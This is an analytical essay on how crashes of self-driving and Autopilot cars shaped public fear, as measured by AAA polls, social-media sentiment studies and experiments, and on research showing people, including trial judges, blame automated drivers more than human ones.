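Papers disagree about which death was the first involving a self-driving car. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names the Florida crash, while *YouTube AV 50K* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) names the one in Tempe. If the crash list in *Data mining Twitter to Improve Automated Vehicle Safety* (McDonald, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is right, a death in China in January 2016, with Autopilot on, came before both. Five days after the Tempe crash, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a concrete divider in California, and its driver died. Of the three American crashes, only the one in Tempe involved an automated driving system, but someone who followed the news loosely could have concluded by April 2018 that self-driving cars had killed three Americans.

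AAA's surveys did not always give a clear measure of trust in self-driving cars. In January 2017, AAA asked drivers whether they wanted "autonomous technology" in their next car, and defined the term to include automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (AAA, 2020) reported that 69% of respondents would feel safer in a self-driving car with a human backup driver, although the Tempe car had one. Respondents may not have known that, or may have assumed that most backup drivers would do the job better.

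Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, points out that every major American news organisation covered Brown's death, and that none of the country's other road deaths that year, more than 40,000 by his count, received nearly as much coverage. Many of the articles leaned towards blaming Brown, and some repeated an unsubstantiated rumour that he had been watching a film.

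The amount of such coverage seems to have little to do with how often the cars crash. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 75 autonomous vehicle incidents, drawn from 565 media reports between July 2014 and February 2025, with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing there. If the news followed the crashes, the press would cover more incidents in months with many official reports, or some months later. The strongest correlation at any delay of up to six months was 0.199, which is not statistically significant. Even if that correlation were real, one series would account for about 4% of the variation in the other. The official data also show five shifts in the level of crashes, only two of which appear in the media data.

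Some of this mismatch is reasonable. Companies have to report even a scraped bumper in California, and editors are right to give more coverage to a death in Arizona. But the mismatch makes headlines a poor guide to how often driverless cars crash.

Media reports can still show how a society interprets a crash. *From Incidents to Insights* describes a study by the sociologist Jack Stilgoe, who read the public statements after Brown's death to see what institutions had learned and what they had ignored. He calls this process "haphazard social learning". Polls measure only the end of it, when people are asked whether they would be afraid.

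### The AAA polls from 2016 to 2025

AAA asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, would trust it, or are unsure.

| Date of the AAA poll | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | – | – | Telephone |
| January 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% | Telephone |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – | Telephone |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% | Telephone |
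| January 2019 | 71% | – | – | Telephone |
| January 2020 | about 60% | 28% | 12% | Mostly online |
| 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% | Mostly online |
| 2022 | 55% | – | – | Mostly online |
| January 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% | Mostly online |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | Mostly online |
| January 2025 | 61% | – | 13% | Mostly online |

(The 2020 figure for fear is what remains after subtracting the other two answers.)

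Sources disagree about 2017 because AAA polled twice that year. AAA's *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018) announced the December result, 63%, in January 2018, so it can be mistaken for a 2018 figure. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) labels it 2017. For the January 2017 poll, Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017) gives 78% and calls it unchanged from 2016, but The Day's *Discomfort with self-driving cars ebbs in latest AAA survey* gives 75% for 2016. The three-point difference is within the margin of error, which may be why Gajanan calls the result unchanged. AAA's fact sheet (2017) gives the figure as "three-quarters", but the shares it lists for the other two answers add up to about 100% when combined with 78%.

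The question's wording may also have changed. AAA's fact sheet for January 2017 refers to "a self-driving vehicle", and its releases from the December poll onwards refer to "a fully self-driving vehicle". If the interviewers made the same change, the 15-point fall during 2017 comes from comparing answers to two different questions. But adding "fully" should put more people off, so it probably doesn't explain the fall.

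The wording of a second question in the poll changed more clearly. In December 2017, 46% said they would feel less safe sharing the road with a self-driving vehicle. In April 2018 the figure was 63%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). By then, a few weeks after a self-driving car had killed a woman walking a bicycle, AAA was asking people to imagine walking or riding a bicycle themselves. The 17-point difference is therefore almost no evidence that people changed their minds.

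In 2020 AAA moved from telephone interviews to a panel that answers mostly online, and it warns against comparing results across the change. (One AAA regional page dates the change to 2021.) The share who were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to 28% in January 2020, presumably because "unsure" is easier to click on a screen than to volunteer to an interviewer. Fear and trust both appear to fall sharply if the change is ignored. AAA's *Most Americans Not Ready for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) put the share who were afraid at only 54%, but this lower figure may be due entirely to the new method rather than to people getting over the Tempe crash.

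### Ten points, give or take four

People usually quote AAA's finding that the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reported that trust had "eroded" after the recent crashes. AAA interviewed 1,004 people in December. It interviewed 1,014 in April, starting 18 days after Herzberg's death, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*.

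Each percentage is an estimate from a sample, so the difference between them is uncertain too. For two separate random samples, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times 0.37}{1004}+\frac{0.73\times 0.27}{1014}}\approx 0.04$$

The rise is therefore 10 points, give or take 4. That margin is slightly too narrow, because the formula assumes a simple random sample and AAA weights its answers to match the population. AAA gives a margin of 4 points for the April poll, but a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3. Widening the margin on the rise by the same ratio makes it roughly 5 points. The rise is still larger than that, so fear was higher in April than in December, unless the two questionnaires differed.

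AAA attributed the 10-point rise in fear to crashes, and subtitled its release "High-profile crashes put a dent in consumer acceptance". But fear had fallen by 15 points between January and December 2017, and AAA cited no event to explain that drop, saying only that Americans were getting more comfortable with the idea of autonomous vehicles. If opinion can shift that much for no particular reason, the crashes may not explain all of the later rise.

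Without the December figure of 63%, the telephone polls run 75%, 78%, 73% and 71%, with no obvious sign that a self-driving car killed a pedestrian between the second and the third. The December figure is much too far from its neighbours to be sampling error in a poll of a thousand people. It could reflect a real rise in trust that the crashes reversed, which is AAA's reading, or something odd about that one survey, such as the order of the questions. We can't tell which from this series, because only one poll shows the dip.

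AAA has described the results of one poll in two different ways. *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (AAA, 2019) reports that attitudes "have not rebounded" since the crashes, while the fact sheet for the same poll (AAA, 2019) describes feelings over the whole period as "mostly unchanged". Asked why, AAA's engineering director, Greg Brannon, said "It's hard to say" and suggested a heightened focus on incidents, or just fear of the unknown.

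AAA's survey is annual, and the April poll is the only extra one it has run so soon after the last. It was taken 18 days after a famous death, and there is no similar poll from a quiet spring to show how much answers drift over four months anyway.

AAA was surprised that Millennials, the generation keenest on the technology, had the biggest rise in fear, from 49% to 64%. The year before, their fear had fallen from 73% to 49%, while baby boomers' had fallen from 85% to 68%. Perhaps younger drivers held their opinions less firmly, so the same influences changed their views more. Some of the difference may also be noise, since subgroups have larger margins of error. Fear rose by about the same amount among men (from 52% to 63%) and women (from 73% to 83%).

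AAA polled before and after the Florida crash, and fear rose from 75% to 78%, a change within the margin of error. Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) described two surveys in which people had become more aware of self-driving cars and slightly less interested in riding in them. The consulting firm AlixPartners ran one of them in mid-July 2016, two weeks after the news broke. A Stanford CIS commentary (2018), written just after Herzberg's death, expressed surprise that Brown's death had not shifted attitudes much. It suggested that hers might, because "whereas few people use Autopilot, almost everyone is a pedestrian." This is a good reason to expect the Tempe crash to have affected attitudes more than the Florida crash, and it did if AAA's April figure is right.

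### The larger jump of 2023

Fear rose from 55% to 68% between the 2022 and 2023 polls, a larger rise than the one in 2018, and this time the polling method had not changed. AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (2023) dates the second poll 13–17 January 2023, so the Cruise robotaxi crash that October cannot have caused the rise. AAA said the increase "likely stems from" high-profile crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology in current cars. Autoblog's *Americans' faith in self-driving cars has tanked, AAA study suggests* (2024) cites one such crash, a pile-up in San Francisco over Thanksgiving 2022 that a Tesla driver blamed on Full Self-Driving.

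That may be right, but a country with this many cars nearly always has a recent crash to point to. The explanation would have been available whatever the poll showed, so it deserves less credit than one that could have failed. The 2024 poll provides a rough test. The Cruise crash had been in the news for weeks by then, and 66% were afraid, two points fewer than the year before. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* still mentions recent incidents raising safety concerns among the public. One could argue that fear was already so high that it had little room to rise, or that it would have fallen further without Cruise. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports 61% for the following January, so perhaps a decline was already coming. These are guesses, and similar guesses could be used to defend any account of 2018.

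The crash coverage probably raised fear in the spring of 2018. The poll came soon after it, and fear rose among both men and women. But the poll series isn't enough evidence to attribute the whole 10-point rise to the coverage.

### What people wrote online

Researchers can use social media posts to compare opinion days, rather than months, before and after a crash. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analyzed over 1.7 million tweets, collected using five keywords, from the 15 days before and after the crashes of March 2018. Software rated how positive or negative each tweet was. The negative share of tweets about "self-driving" or "autonomous" technology rose from 14% before the crashes to 46% after. For tweets about Uber, the negative share rose from 19% to 30%, and the positive share fell from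 27% to 23%.

By this measure, the technology's reputation suffered three times as much damage as that of the company whose car killed Herzberg. People seem to have generalised well beyond the company at fault.

The comparison is weak, though, because Uber in 2018 was mostly an app for hailing human drivers. Many of the tweets that mentioned it must have been about late pickups and fares, and the death in Arizona would not have affected those tweets. The two crashes also came five days apart, so the 15-day window can't separate the reaction to Uber's automated driving system from the reaction to Tesla's driver assistance.

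The bigger problem is that the software scores wording, which may not reflect people's opinions of self-driving cars. McDonald and colleagues say theirs looks up each word in a list of positive and negative values, adds the values up, and adjusts the total for words such as "not", "very" and "but". The New York Times headline on Tempe began "Self-driving Uber car kills pedestrian in Arizona". A word list would presumably score that as negative because of "kills", though it expresses no opinion about self-driving cars. After a death, people share such headlines by the thousand, so the proportion of posts scored as negative rises even if nobody has changed their mind.

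McDonald and colleagues collected tweets from the ten days before and after each of 12 events between 2014 and 2019, including crashes and announcements. After filtering out irrelevant tweets, they counted 454 from before the Tempe crash and 10,363 from after it. For the Florida crash, the count rose from 2,214 to 12,804. It rose from 761 to 3,650 after a minor crash in Las Vegas, in which a delivery truck backed into a driverless shuttle. Audi's announcement of a Level 3 car raised it only from 2,378 to 4,437. Crashes evidently prompt more discussion than announcements do. Sentiment was mostly neutral, but tweets about crashes, fault and safety leaned negative.

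These counts are rough. The ten days before the California Tesla crash include five days after the Tempe crash, when there should have been many tweets about self-driving cars, yet the count is only 1,393. The first step of the search also used keywords such as "crash", "fatality" and "killed", which favours tweets about crashes.

A smaller study gives a reason for more caution in using tweets to measure public trust. *The autonomous vehicle social network*, by Jefferson and McDonald, examined tweets around another Tesla Autopilot crash and found that positive and negative sentiment both decreased afterwards. If negative sentiment measured distrust, it should have gone up. A small share of accounts wrote most of the tweets, and other users rarely retweeted them. Lesteven and Thebert (2022) add that Twitter users are mainly young, educated and urban.

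Li and colleagues scored the sentiment of about 19,000 YouTube comments from −1 to 1. Average sentiment peaked in February 2018, dropped steeply in March and rose again within a few months. They describe this as trust being destroyed and rebuilt. The average might also have changed because the comments were on different videos, such as one of a fatal crash in March and one of a new car in May, and often came from different people.

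*Investigating The Impacting Factors on The Public's Attitudes Towards Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) covers a longer period, with more than 30,000 tweets a month from January 2019, and finds that average sentiment was stable and slightly positive. Another Tesla driver died in Florida with Autopilot on in March 2019, but the largest monthly drop in sentiment came later, and the paper suggests COVID-19 as the cause.

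### Experiments with good and bad news

An experiment, unlike a poll, can give bad news to some people and not to others. In 2018 Anania and colleagues found that positive information about driverless vehicles made people more willing to ride in one, and negative information made them less willing. McDonald and colleagues cite similar earlier work, in which idealised descriptions of automated cars, or explanations of safety issues, made people more inclined to adopt them.

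People who have just read that something is dangerous have the danger in mind when they answer a question about it, and can probably guess what the researcher expects, so a negative answer is unsurprising and may establish little. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants read favourable or unfavourable news articles about robots that work beside people in factories. They rated the favourable articles more positively, especially in how the articles made them feel. This confirms that they noticed the slant but doesn't show that they adopted it. Factory robots also differ from cars that share people's streets.

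One survey with a similar design found no effect. In 2021 the polling company Morning Consult asked people about autonomous vehicles, told them about a series of Tesla crashes and the federal investigation into them, and asked again. The share who trusted the vehicles rose by one point, within the two-point margin of error, and the share who did not trust them stayed the same, according to Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*. Many respondents had probably heard about the crashes already, so the survey told them little that was new. They may also have been reluctant to contradict an answer they gave a minute earlier. Or they may have seen, correctly, that crashes involving driver assistance are weak evidence about autonomous vehicles.

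Tesla's own image did suffer after a crash in April 2021. YouGov's *Tesla's Autopilot woes cause bad buzz* reports that the brand's impression score, which nets positive against negative feelings, fell from 14.2 to 8.8 in about a week. Its reputation score, based on whether people would be proud or embarrassed to work there, barely moved, from 18.6 to 17.9. Together with the Morning Consult result, this hints that people can hold a crash against one company without holding it against the wider technology, contrary to what the tweets from 2018 suggest. But the two surveys took place months apart and asked different people different questions.

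None of this covers people who learn about the cars in more than one way. In 2016, Feldhütter and colleagues studied the influence of media reports combined with experience of an automated car, which is more realistic for anyone who goes on to ride in one. Pittsburgh residents could have a similar mix of influences outside the laboratory because Uber tested its cars there. BikePGH, a local cycling and walking group, surveyed residents in 2017 and 2019, before and after the Tempe crash, and many of them had encountered the test cars on the road. But the respondents were volunteers and not the same panel both times, so a difference between the two years could come from who chose to answer. Penmetsa and colleagues note that chances to interact with the technology have tended to improve people's view of it.

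### How long an effect should last

Two theories from research on risk explain why one crash could frighten so many people, and they differ about what happens next.

The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kahl, drawing on an article by Shariff and colleagues, applies it to self-driving cars. If someone who had never ridden in one was asked in April 2018 whether she would be afraid to, she could probably think only of Herzberg. She would know of far more deaths in ordinary cars, but she would also have thousands of uneventful journeys to remember. Vivid emotion also makes the risk feel larger.

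If this is the main cause, the effect should fade with the memory, over weeks or months, and return when something reminds people of the crash. It should also be weaker in people who have ridden in the cars.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory called the social amplification of risk, which covers institutions as well as individual psychology. News of a hazard passes through "stations", such as reporters, officials, campaigners, companies and friends, each of which can strengthen or weaken the signal. Regulators then write rules, investors withdraw and companies suspend operations, all of which creates more news. The theory also covers large risks that get little attention, and ordinary road deaths are a fair example. How far a signal travels depends partly on what people take the event to mean for the future, so a death that seems to reveal something about an unfamiliar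 technology can have effects far greater than the direct harm.

On this account, a crash can still have an effect after people have forgotten it, because a programme may still be suspended or a new law still in force. It can also affect companies that had no part in it, if officials and investors treat all companies in the industry alike.

The data from 2018 fit either theory. Sentiment in YouTube comments recovered within a few months, which suggests a fading memory. AAA's January 2019 poll, ten months after the Tempe crash, still found 71% of respondents afraid, which suggests a more lasting effect, unless 71% was the normal level and December 2017 was the exception. The NTSB also reminded people of the crash when it published preliminary findings two months later and adopted its full report in November 2019, which makes the theories harder to separate. To tell them apart, a researcher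 would need to poll the same people every few weeks through a period without crash news, and compare places where the authorities reacted with places where they did not.

### Fear and use

In 2018, almost nowhere in the country offered taxi rides with no one in the driver's seat, so hardly anyone AAA surveyed that year could have acted on their fear by refusing one. The rise in fear therefore doesn't show that anyone avoided robotaxis.

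Autopilot is different because people were using it. By the time Brown's death became public, they had driven more than 130 million miles on it, according to a Tesla count cited in Physics Today. The natural test of their trust would be whether they drove a smaller share of their miles on Autopilot in July 2016 than in June, but none of the polls or tweet studies measured that. A drop would not have been bad if it came from drivers who had trusted the system too much.

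In January 2017, six months after the news from Florida, AAA found that 59% of drivers wanted what it called autonomous technology in their next car. In January 2023, when fear of self-driving cars had just jumped by 13 points, six in ten still said they would definitely or probably want driver assistance features. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reported that 64% wanted automatic emergency braking. If AAA is right that crashes involving driver assistance caused the 2023 jump, then people became more afraid of fully self-driving cars, which those crashes did not involve, and still wanted driver assistance. They may have had different features in mind, since someone can want a car that brakes in an emergency without wanting one that steers.

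By 2025, AAA could ask drivers about robotaxis that were already in service. In that year's poll, 74% of drivers had heard of robotaxis, and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one. The 53% figure still measures intention, mostly among people in cities without the service. Measuring how a crash affects use would require ride counts from before and after it, preferably from several cities, some with heavy news coverage of the crash and some with little.

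## Why a machine's crash is judged differently from a driver's

Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe caused alarm partly because a woman was killed and partly because a machine killed her. Researchers have tried to separate these two reactions by showing some people a machine making a mistake and others a person making the same one.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments of this kind tested forecasting rather than driving. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people predict real outcomes, such as how well MBA students had done or how many airline passengers had left from each American state. According to *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), some participants first watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a human forecaster, and others watched both or neither. All of them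 then chose whether to tie their rewards to the algorithm's future forecasts or to the human's.

*Algorithm Aversion* reports that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it, and less likely to choose it over a human who forecast worse, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation, which they call algorithm aversion, is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

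Forecasts are nearly always at least slightly wrong, so anyone who watches an algorithm forecast will see it err repeatedly, whereas a robotaxi passenger can ride for months without seeing a serious mistake. The forecasting experiments also measured confidence and choice but not blame, which is what most people talk about after a crash.

### The same crash with two kinds of driver

Researchers usually study blame with vignettes, short descriptions of a crash that are identical except for who was driving. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people in Britain six vignettes and asked them to rate the driver's blame from 0 to 100. In one, the car ahead brakes unexpectedly on a highway and the driver runs into it. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human for the same mistakes. In a second study, 317 people also blamed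 the machine more overall, although the result for simple situations was inconclusive.

Blame also depended a good deal on the situation. In the second study, human and machine drivers averaged about 73 points of blame for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones. When Franklin and colleagues tested the five stories separately, they found a significant difference in blame between human and machine in only two.

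These participants thought a mistake was more likely when the machine was driving, so the extra blame doesn't seem to come from expecting machines to drive better. If they meant it, they were holding the machine to a standard they didn't think it would meet. But Franklin and colleagues asked them only after they had read five stories about crashes, so their answers are a weak measure of what they expected beforehand.

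In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) describe more specifically what people expect. They asked 206 people in Britain to imagine being a passenger in six incidents, such as a child running out from between parked cars or a deer jumping into the road. Half read that the driver was an automated system with "an impeccable safety record", and half read that it was an experienced human with the same record. Each incident had three versions: a near miss, a crash without injuries and a crash with injuries.

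In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the automated system more than the human driver and trusted it less to drive safely in future. The extra blame appeared only when the car hit something, and after a near miss participants blamed the two drivers about equally. *The Blame Game*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, also gives the results averaged over all six incidents. On average, the difference in blame falls just short of statistical significance, but the difference in trust is clear.

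In the sixth incident, by contrast, people step out from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because a person should guess that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road, while people don't expect a computer to make that kind of guess. They do expect a computer to react faster when something appears without warning.

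Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 more people and four incidents, each written with either a strong or a weak warning sign. In the strong version of one incident, a pedestrian stands facing the road, looks both ways and steps out. In the weak version, he faces away from the road and steps out backwards. As predicted, participants blamed the automated system more when the warning was weak and the human driver more when it was strong. The statistical evidence for this switch was modest (p = 0.032), and the experiment used only four stories.

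A robotaxi may be judged most harshly, relative to a human driver, for sudden crashes, which are often the hardest for anyone to avoid. The harsher judgment could still be sensible, since a computer that continuously monitors every direction should do better than a person when a child runs into the road. It is unfair when no car could have stopped in the distance available, but readers of a short news story usually can't tell whether that was the case.

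The evidence from other vignettes is mixed. Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) compared human and AI drivers in *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, but later researchers disagree about what they found. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as finding that people blame an AI driver more than a human one for hitting a jaywalker. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, say the study used a fictional newspaper article in which the car either rushed a sick man to hospital or had an accident that killed a passenger. They report that readers praised the automated car more than the human for the rescue but blamed the two equally for the death. The study's title fits Zhang and colleagues' account better. Both accounts could be right if they describe different parts of the work, but the study shouldn't count for much on either side.

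In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no double standard. Their vignettes covered automated driving, medicine and military decisions, and in each the agent either broke a norm or kept to it. Participants blamed agents more for breaking a norm, and to the same degree whether the agent was human or machine. Perhaps a clear violation leaves less room for assumptions about what a machine should have been able to do. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left it unclear who was responsible for the accidents in their study, as it is in many real crashes.

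### What judges did

People who fill in online surveys have no particular reason to be careful. Rachlinski and Wistrich put similar questions to 967 trial judges, mostly American, at judicial training conferences. The judges read about a taxi company whose self-driving and ordinary cars had similar accident rates. One of its taxis had hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building interfered with either the driver's vision or the car's sensors.

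In the first experiment, 531 judges divided the fault for a crash between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and glancing at her phone. Judges given the self-driving version put 52% of the fault on the taxi on average, compared with 43% for those given the human-driven version. In the states where these judges sat, a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. Among judges given the self-driving version, 67% put at least half the fault on the taxi, which would let her recover some money, compared with 51% of those given the human-driven version.

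Some of the judges read a version that named the human driver. They assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. The self-driving car's 52% was significantly higher than Brad's and DeShawn's shares but not Bonnie's. The penalty for being a computer is therefore not hugely bigger than the one some of these judges seem to have given a driver for being a woman. However, the differences among the three human drivers were too small to be sure of on this measure.

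The judges' awards in the second experiment are harder to defend. The company had accepted full liability, the two sides had already settled the medical bills and lost wages, and the 436 judges had only to decide how much to award for the pedestrian's pain and suffering. Her injuries were the same in both versions of the case, but judges awarded an average of $330,000 when the car drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove.

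A few very large awards pull those averages up, and the median was $100,000 in both versions. The clearest difference was in the share of judges who awarded nothing, which was 13% for the human-driven taxi and 6% for the self-driving one. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them noted that they hadn't been told enough. The overall difference was still significant after Rachlinski and Wistrich allowed for the skew. They suggest that judges may have imagined the self-driving taxi hitting harder, since a human often brakes at the last moment, or may have used the award to punish the company.

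### When a person and a car share the driving

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) seem to have found the opposite for semi-autonomous cars. When both the driver and the car made an error, people blamed the car less than the driver. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* includes cars with driver assistance in this category.

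The two sets of findings are compatible because the comparisons are different. Franklin and colleagues' participants judged either a human or a machine driving alone, while Awad and colleagues' participants had to decide between a human and a machine in the same car. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people regard the automated system as the better driver, so a human who overrides it or fails to supervise it properly looks worse by comparison. The same high opinion makes the machine look worse when it drives alone and hits someone.

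If a car on driver assistance fails to detect a stopped lorry while the person at the wheel is looking at a phone, most of the blame goes to that person, whose job was to catch such failures. With nobody at the wheel, the blame has to go to the system or the company behind it. Awad and colleagues' result therefore applies to Autopilot and to test cars with operators, such as the one in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. It doesn't show how people will judge a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat.

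Sharing control with a driver doesn't always shield the automation from blame. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports a study of semi-autonomous cars in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. The study appears to be Liu and Du's. In their experiment, either the human or the system caused the crash alone, so participants weren't dividing the blame for two errors. Another problem, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the study called the system's failure a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness", and those words may imply different amounts of blame whoever is driving.

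In a related study by Liu, Du and Li, participants read about a crash much like the one in Tempe, in which the operator was distracted and a pedestrian died. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that a slim majority thought the operator should have full legal responsibility.

Researchers draw opposite warnings from this. In *Public blame accidents on drivers more than their automated cars* (2019), Awad worries that the public may "unintentionally go soft" on manufacturers, who would then have less reason to make their cars safer. Rachlinski and Wistrich worry that courts will slow the adoption of a safer technology by being too hard on self-driving cars. Both could happen, the first with driver assistance and the second with robotaxis. A company like Tesla, which sells driver assistance and operates robotaxis, could get too little blame for some crashes and too much for others.

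### How safe people want the car to be

People also set a safety standard for self-driving cars before any crash. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and how safe they considered their own driving.

In a survey of 1,745 people, the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average human driver. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer before they would ride in it, and this self-rating predicted the level of safety they required better than age or gender did.

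Some of those self-ratings could be true, because most people are safer than the average if a minority of reckless drivers cause most accidents. The second survey avoided this problem because its 896 respondents estimated what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so half of the respondents placed themselves among the safest 24% of drivers. At least half of those people must be wrong, assuming the sample represents the country's drivers.

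A woman who gives that median answer puts herself in the top quarter of drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers at that level have 3 crashes per million miles, drivers in the middle have 5, and a self-driving car has 4. She refuses to switch to the car because she thinks it would raise her crash rate from 3 to 4. If she is really in the middle, it would lower her rate from 5 to 4. In that case her reasoning is sound, but her estimate of her own crash rate is wrong. The car would have to get below 3 to convince her that it is safer, even though anything below 5 would make her safer.

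This reasoning suits a car she would buy and use in place of her own driving. It suits a robotaxi less well, because a robotaxi often replaces a taxi driver, and believing that she drives better than most people gives her no reason to think that the taxi driver does. She should require the same level of safety from both. But in the third study, 1,925 people recruited online wanted, on average, a human driver who was safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car that was safer than 79%. Overrating their own driving can't explain the 11-point difference, since people in both groups did that.

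Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, but they use the term more broadly than Dietvorst and colleagues did. Nobody in these surveys had just watched a machine make a mistake, so the difference is a preference for a human driver over an equally safe machine. A few people preferred the machine. In the second survey, 19 respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car that was among the worst 1% of drivers, and only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

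People's high opinion of their own driving may not explain why they demand so much of self-driving cars. In the third study, half of the participants first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. Their ratings of their own driving fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they asked less of human drivers. What they asked of self-driving cars did not change significantly, though it should have if self-ratings set the standard for the car. Shariff and colleagues accept that the causal link may be weak. Some of the correlation in the surveys may just come from people who give high answers to every question.

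Advertising a robotaxi as the safe alternative to human drivers may make people judge its crashes more harshly, because they may come to see it as a safety device. Shariff and colleagues describe research by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from things that are supposed to protect us. People awarded more in punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of doing harm itself, although the second would leave far fewer people unprotected.

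High standards do harm if they keep people in more dangerous cars. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. That estimate assumes people use the cars. But these thresholds are all answers to hypothetical questions, and someone who asks for the 79th percentile in a survey may get into a robotaxi without looking up its record.

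### What softens the judgement

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator and staged a crash that was clearly another car's fault. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, people who had been driving blamed the other car, while people in a self-driving car blamed their own. But when the self-driving car had a name and a human voice, people trusted it more and were more forgiving.

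The voice had no effect on the steering, but the extra trust was deserved in this crash because the car had done nothing wrong. After a crash that was the car's fault, the same voice might discourage people from making a reasonable complaint. Zhang and colleagues ask whether this would be deceitful. They also think humanlike features could change what people expect of a car and how much they blame it.

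*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Robotaxi passengers can't modify much, and letting them adjust the driving could be dangerous. Letting them choose the route or press a button to pull over might have some of the same effect, but this experiment doesn't show that.

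Tariq and colleagues varied whether people or algorithms seemed the normal choice for a job. In one scenario, a college tested its admissions process, which missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. In the other, a factory check missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Either a person or an algorithm had made the errors. Separately, participants read that either people or algorithms were the conventional choice, meaning that they had done the job for ten years, 85% of the field used them and the system depended on them. The table shows how seriously participants took the errors, from 1 to 6, and how many would still recommend the person or algorithm that made them.

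| Scenario and conventional choice | Seriousness, person's errors | Seriousness, algorithm's errors | Recommend the person | Recommend the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, people | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, people | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

Participants took the algorithm's errors more seriously than the person's in every row, but the gap was much smaller when algorithms were the conventional choice. In the admissions scenario, the gap narrowed mostly because participants judged the person more harshly, while the algorithm's rating barely changed. Their recommendations changed far more. In the loudspeaker scenario, participants came to prefer the algorithm to the person when both had missed 12 faults.

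Something similar may happen to robotaxis as they become ordinary, but nobody in these scenarios could get hurt, and robotaxis are a long way from doing 85% of the driving anywhere. Tariq and colleagues also changed the history, the market share and the dependence together, so they can't tell whether ten years of familiarity would be enough on its own.

### The company's choice to deploy the car

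Arguably, judging the machine more harshly is not a bias. A taxi driver dazzled by glare has about a second to react, while a robotaxi company has had years to think about glare, has decided for itself when the testing was good enough, and makes money from every ride. Rachlinski and Wistrich allow that judges might reasonably see a moment's inattention differently from the decisions of a team of engineers. German law already treats the two differently, since it doubled the maximum liability for death or injury when it legalised automated cars.

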